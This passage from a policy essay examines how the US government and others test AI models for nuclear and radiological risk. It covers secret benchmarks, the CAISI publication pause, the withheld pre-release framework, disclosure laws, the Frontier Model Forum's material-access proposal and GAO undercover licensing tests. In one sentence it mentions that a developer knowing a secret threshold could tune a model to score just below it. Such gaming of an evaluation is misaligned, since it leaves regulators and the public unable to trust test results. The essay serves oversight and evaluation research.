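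The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two reasons: Biden's version had burdened the government with ideological mandates and made it dependent on single suppliers. Neither reason concerns testing AI for nuclear risks, so the NNSA's instructions may have been rescinded only because the whole memorandum was.

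The words "nuclear" and "radiological" do not appear in the new memorandum. Most of its testing provisions are meant to check whether AI systems the government wants to use are reliable and secure. The Secretary of Energy must help develop partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology from theft and attack, and this work could include joint red-teaming. Trump also ordered a classified annex by early September, which could contain requirements to test AI for nuclear risks without the public knowing.

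The NNSA may not need a presidential instruction to test AI models. It was testing Claude before Biden issued his, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary contracts that do not depend on the old memorandum. The obligation to test has gone, along with the time limits and the yearly assessment for the President.

One clause might protect some tests. Trump told agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against his policies, but allowed waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying from a company but keep testing its models. His February order against Anthropic did not distinguish between buying and testing.

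The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a different kind of classified test. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a secret benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to such models.

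*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), introduces the order as a plan to vet models for national security risks 30 days before public release. But the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and the access it provides lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it well before the public does.

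The strongest models tend to be strong at both nuclear physics and cyber tasks, so the NSA would probably see most of the models that the NNSA would want to test. A model could still, in theory, excel at nuclear physics and fall below the cyber threshold. But neither the Department of Energy nor CAISI has a named role in the review, although the officials in charge must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The order does not specify whether developers should remove safeguards, and the government will share its assessments with them only "as appropriate".

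### The reported pause in CAISI's publications

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would continue to evaluate models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials.

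Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) cited one unnamed person as saying that CAISI also had to take down its announcement of the May agreements soon after posting it. A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's plans. The Commerce Department declined to say why CAISI had no role in the order.

No public document confirms the instruction, and the executive order does not ban publication. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces a letter of 30 June in which the senator asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". But Budd referred only to "reports" of the directive, so the letter does not independently confirm it. The pause probably happened, since the accounts are consistent and officials did not deny them, but the public evidence comes from only a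 few anonymous people.

CAISI had been publishing very little about nuclear risk, so a pause would have hidden little on that subject. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its British counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered cyber, biological and software abilities but had no nuclear section. Budd's example of valuable published work is CAISI's research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

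### The unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework at the end of July 2026 and decided not to publish it. According to The Next Web, the cyber benchmarks and the threshold were classified but the framework itself was not. An official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The known details of the framework come from people at White House briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Biden's memorandum had included them in the NNSA's programme, with good reason, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Open models are also the easiest to test in secret, because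 the NNSA can copy one onto a classified system without asking the developer.

A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that even the participating companies, which had commented on a draft of the rules, were relying essentially on memory for the final version. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear who the trusted partners were, or whether they might include foreign governments.

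Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government agreed that month to produce documents, but on 30 October it refused to release any of them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal. The 30 records run to 60 pages:

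- The framework itself takes up seven pages and has the date 31 July.
- A draft of an executive order on AI security takes up another seven. It is the only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 are messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, about which trusted partners could receive a model before release.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. This seems to conflict with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The seven pages may include the secret threshold, or officials may have classified the document later, which the rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

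### Voluntary tests and actual restrictions

Trump's order bars reading its testing section as authorising mandatory licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless argues that a licensing system exists in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's strongest models offline until July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

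The order and the criticism can both be accurate, because Trump disclaimed only what that section of the order might authorise, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other laws. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model knows that the government has already forced one developer to withdraw its products.

If a secret test can delay a model's release, the developer needs to know enough about the result to dispute it. The government could perhaps show company engineers which cyberattack the model carried out, but it might be unable to show them anything specific about a nuclear finding. No public account suggests that a nuclear finding has ever delayed a release.

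### Arguments for secrecy and for publication

The strongest arguments for secrecy apply to the tests themselves. Published questions and marked answers could help an attacker. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to hand over unreleased models. The government says its lists of trusted partners come from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence.

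Critics mostly accept this secrecy but object to hiding everything else. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thinks it reasonable to classify details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argues that if the framework is secret, people may suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and political punishment when they block one. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, makes a similar case and adds that neither Congress nor outside experts can oversee the process. Companies that have not been briefed may also decline to volunteer because they do not know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor.

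The critics have the better case on the framework. Officials have withheld all seven pages, which keeps the programme's rules secret as well as its tests. The framework is meant to tell developers how to take part, and officials could remove a classified threshold and publish the rest.

Budd argues that published findings help other researchers to build on them, but this applies only weakly to nuclear results, because the useful details can't be published. The argument about trust applies more strongly to nuclear risk than to cyber risk. Independent researchers can run their own cyber tests and may notice if the government's verdict looks wrong, whereas they have no adequate nuclear test to compare with the NNSA's. It would have been sensible to publish the third part of Biden's yearly assessment, on whether the methods were adequate. Officials could have said how they checked their graders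 and what baseline they used without revealing any questions.

### The outside auditors

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would add another kind of check by forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will apply.

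No public information indicates that the auditors will have security clearances. The government, not the company hiring them, would have to grant the clearances. It would also have to accept that the auditors needed to know an AI model's results on a particular nuclear test, and an audit of internal controls gives it little reason to do either.

Even when a test is secret, auditors without clearances could check which version of a model the company gave the NNSA, whether the public later received the same version, and whether the company followed the guidance it got back. They could not tell whether the NNSA's verdict was right. If they record only that the government tested the model, readers might wrongly think the auditors had assessed the verdict themselves.

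Illinois will be stricter, requiring annual independent audits of large developers there from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But a state cannot give its auditors access to federal nuclear secrets either.

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These risks include expert-level help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security, public safety or trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

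That works well for a document that a company holds but cannot publish. It is much less useful for classified nuclear tests like the NNSA's, because the company never receives the detailed results and so has almost nothing to redact.

The California law also contains a baseline of sorts, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. A lawyer could check this for a biology answer by searching the literature. A search might also turn up a public claim similar to a nuclear answer, but only someone with a clearance could say whether the similarity was substantial, and the no-comment rule would discourage them from saying so.

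New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California law closely and also allows redactions. Its deadline for reporting serious safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on a regulator than on the public. Developers that sign it must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive details. The AI Office is supposed to receive the full report, except where national security laws require redactions. An American developer could use that exception to withhold Restricted Data, so the AI Office would have no more access to the NNSA's evidence than the public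 has.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release, publishes more results than CAISI but very little about nuclear risk. The government's February 2025 announcement of the institute's present name listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime among its concerns but did not mention nuclear weapons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes results for chemistry and biology, with comparisons between models and human experts, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons.

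The institute has found a way to publish sensitive findings in the subjects it does cover. Its first results, in May 2024, came from more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. It published the scores of five unnamed models alongside those of human experts, but not the questions. Readers could see roughly how capable the models were but could not reproduce the test or tell which companies had made them. The NNSA could publish a similar comparison if its reviewers agreed that the average scores and the human baseline revealed no secrets.

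Britain has its own nuclear weapons and people who know how they work, so the institute could in principle find graders with security clearances. It may have done so privately or left the subject to the United States, but its published work does not show which.

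## The Frontier Model Forum and the GAO: measuring access to material

A nuclear weapon needs nuclear material, however good its design. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has therefore proposed that evaluators test whether AI helps someone get the material or attack the places that hold it, rather than whether it helps them design a weapon. Success would then depend on getting past guards, barriers and checks, which people can judge without knowing how a weapon works. Nobody has published such a test of AI. The closest public evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, whose undercover investigators tested the controls on radioactive material.

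### The 2025 workshops

During 2025 the Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental research centre, brought AI developers together with specialists in nuclear security (protecting nuclear material and sites from theft and sabotage). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes online meetings in July and October, along with separate consultations. VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025) reports a half-day meeting and a panel discussion on 2 December, with speakers from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and INTERPOL. Both took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Neither organisation's written account gives the number of experts consulted, so it is hard to know how widely they agreed.

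Drawing on the workshops, Case Lackner and Kara argue that a non-state group probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon but might manage a crude device with information that is already public. If so, the main obstacle is getting the material, which states mostly keep at heavily guarded sites, rather than secrecy about design. Theodore Taylor had argued much the same in the 1970s, and OpenAI mentioned physical barriers when it stopped tracking nuclear risk.

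The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary published on 30 January, names the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and the sabotage of a nuclear facility that seriously harms people and the environment as the two outcomes the experts considered most severe. An attacker would not need a weapon design to sabotage a facility.

Experts had told the Forum that it was hard to make progress on nuclear risk without deep expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum said this problem "can be effectively avoided" by studying what comes before weapons development. It added that nuclear knowledge is hard to call harmful by itself, because an attacker still needs the material. It might therefore be better to focus on testing and strengthening the security of sites than on testing AI models.

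That last suggestion would test whether a site's defences hold, but not whether a model helped the attacker. To measure uplift, evaluators would have to test the same defences against people with AI and people without it.

### What AI might add

The Frontier Model Forum lists three general concerns, which it calls preliminary. AI might combine scattered public information about nuclear sites, help with planning, or help deceive people and systems. The Forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones. Civilian nuclear operators have long been open with the public about safety, and this openness may have been less risky when people had to request documents and work through them by hand.

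Workshop participants generally expected AI to help most with preparation. But Case Lackner and Kara report that some experts doubted how much of this help was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. Their objection concerns the baseline, and no one at the workshops appears to have measured what a person can do with those older tools.

### One set of secrets for another

The main objection to the Forum's proposal, which the Forum notes in its own summary, is that much of the information about site security is also sensitive or classified. The proposal therefore still faces the problem of secrecy, but for site security instead of weapon design.

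The exchange may still be worth making. An operator who learns of a weakness can fix it, which makes the old answer much less useful, whereas a leaked fact about weapon physics stays true. The operator also knows the correct answers for its own site, so in principle it could examine what a model produces and tell the developer only whether there was cause for concern, much as the NNSA did with Claude. But every site has its own arrangements, so a good result at one is weak evidence about another, and no developer could make a separate grading agreement with every operator in the world.

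Case Lackner and Kara draw a similar conclusion about safeguards. They think it is unrealistic to expect AI developers to block every way of misusing a model against sites, because sites vary so much and are often so secretive. They expect the responsibility to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community.

This conclusion suits the AI companies. The Forum funded the workshops, and by December 2025 Kara was its AI safety manager, although the report describes itself as independent research. The argument for the conclusion is still a good one. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and sites will have to defend themselves against people who do. That is a reason for better security at the sites, but developers are still responsible for finding out what their own models contribute.

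### Work since January 2026

The Forum said that future work might develop shared accounts of the most plausible threats, and also tests that use no sensitive or classified information. The tests would be more useful here because they would show whether the proposal can work. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no later paper on nuclear security, though a July brief on testing in several languages covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. The Forum may have done more work that it has not released.

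Other groups have adopted parts of the idea. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, includes the acquisition of resources among the stages at which evaluators should look for uplift. But one of its criteria is the quality of the model's instructions, so a test of acquisition built this way would still need an answer key to judge those instructions.

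In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), which followed the meeting, asks developers to assess new abilities before release and calls for nuclear facilities to become more resilient to theft and sabotage aided by AI. It does not propose a way to measure those abilities or that resilience. The meeting's organisers explain in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but weapons experts have to judge when it becomes a concrete danger.

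NTI's *Strengthening IAEA Nuclear Security Guidance at a Pivotal Moment* reports that the IAEA is revising its nuclear security recommendations for the first time in more than a decade. If governments want sites to test themselves against adversaries who use AI, the revised recommendations would be an obvious place to include this.

### The GAO's undercover tests

The GAO's tests concern radioactive sources, such as those that hospitals use. A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the states (39 by 2022) that have taken over this part of its work. In the tests reported in 2007 and 2016, undercover investigators applied for licences. In the one reported in 2022, they placed orders for material. Investigators can see whether a regulator grants the licence or a sale goes through, so they don't need a secret answer key to judge the result.

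| Report | What investigators attempted | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 licence applications | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 3 licence applications | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 3 orders for material | 2 | 1 |

World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC* (2007) reports that the NRC granted one application and a state regulator halted the other. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that regulators turned down two of the three later applicants. In both years, sellers also agreed to supply material to the investigators.

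The outcomes in the last row are observable and undisputed, but the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) presents two purchases from two sellers as its main finding. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* counts a third order, which failed. This is apparently an order that GAO describes separately, in an appendix on a test of customs checks that it abandoned because of safety and security concerns. The success rate is therefore either two out of two or two out of three.

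The GAO's 2022 report is the public version of a more sensitive one. It leaves out information about the investigative process and a finding that someone could exploit, but still describes what the GAO attempted, the outcome, its recommendations and the regulator's response. Auditors can report a refusal or a sale without revealing the method. Almost none of the equivalent information is public for the NNSA's tests of Claude.

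### How the regulator responded

The NRC reacted fastest to the first test. It suspended its licensing programme on 1 June 2007 and issued stricter interim guidance eleven days later, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007). New applicants would receive a visit or have to appear in person. But in a public statement, the NRC (2007) played down the danger, calling the risk from the materials small and comparing the radiation from the kind of device the GAO had in mind to that from a medical scan.

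After learning of the second test in October 2015, the NRC wrote to the 37 states that then issued licences, provided more training and set up two working groups. In its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, it maintained that its licensing rules were still adequate. New guidance in 2019 eventually satisfied the auditors on one of their three recommendations.

In 2022 the NRC reminded licence holders of their duties and agreed with most of what the GAO recommended. But it saw no sufficient basis for immediate orders and planned to change its rules instead. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on the draft rule, so it went no further. In March 2026 GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open, and the NRC expected to finish work on one of them in early 2027. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), a GAO follow-up, says in its title that the NRC "Has Not Taken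 Steps to Address Certain Radiological Security Risks".

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as serious harm. According to the GAO, the NRC considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation when it decides how tightly to control a source. The GAO would also count the costs of evacuation, clean-up and disruption, which it thinks could run to billions of dollars. So the two agencies could disagree about whether the same successful purchase mattered. AI evaluators who adopted tests like these would have the same argument over thresholds.

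### A baseline without AI

None of these tests involved AI, and all of them took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so they provide evidence about the baseline but cannot show uplift. In the 2022 test, the GAO's investigators used only public information and technology, which makes them a reasonable model of capable outsiders. However, they were professionals, and a beginner might have done worse.

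Eight attempts make a very small baseline. Four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84%, even if we ignore the difference between applying for a licence and ordering material. A baseline success rate near 50% would also leave little room to measure uplift as a ratio, because a model that made every attempt succeed would only double the rate. Evaluators would learn more from testing people who usually fail without help, or from measuring the time and effort that success takes.

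The GAO reported eight attempts in fifteen years, far too few for a proper comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% at the usual significance level, evaluators would need about 93 attempts with AI and 93 without. Officials also become more careful after each test, as they did in 2007, so later attempts would face different controls from earlier ones. Results depend on the official as well as the applicant, and the GAO attributed the mixed results of 2016 largely to how closely officials had scrutinised the applicants.

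An AI company also could not run such a trial itself, because deceiving a regulator to obtain radioactive material is a crime. It could instead ask former officials to judge mock applications prepared with and without a model. This would be a proxy test, and the graders would know they were looking for deception, but they would not need a clearance for weapons secrets.

### Radiological risk, states and design

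Measuring access suits radiological weapons best, since obtaining the material is a large part of the difficulty. Case Lackner and Kara left radioactive sources out of their report to keep its scope manageable, but the GAO's tests cover them. Those tests don't assess theft from a guarded nuclear site, which is a different task from passing a licence check.

The proposal is much less useful when applied to states. A government that already has nuclear material does not face the obstacle the workshops identified, and one that can produce its own faces it in a different form. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that inspectors have long concentrated on the production of material, partly because the final steps of making a weapon are hard to observe. They worry that AI could replace some of the scarce expertise a secret programme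 needs to produce the material and make the weapon.

Allison and Herzog express the balance as RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a state's ability to hide a programme at time t and D is the ability of others to detect it. They start with P at 20 and D at 50, which gives −30, meaning that the detectors are ahead. The index is useful for working out what follows if P grows faster than D. But they chose the starting values themselves to reflect expert opinion, and they offer the index to structure the analysis, not to forecast. An evaluator would still have to find out how much a particular AI model adds to P, and measuring what it adds in expertise means grading its answers.

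Help with design matters even for groups without material, although access is their main obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1% chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 10% chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is 0.1%. A model that doubled the second figure would double the overall chance to 0.2%, just as doubling the first would. For a state that already has the material, the first figure is 100%, so the overall chance equals the second. A model could pass a test of access and still be very good at designing weapons, because the test would not measure help with design.
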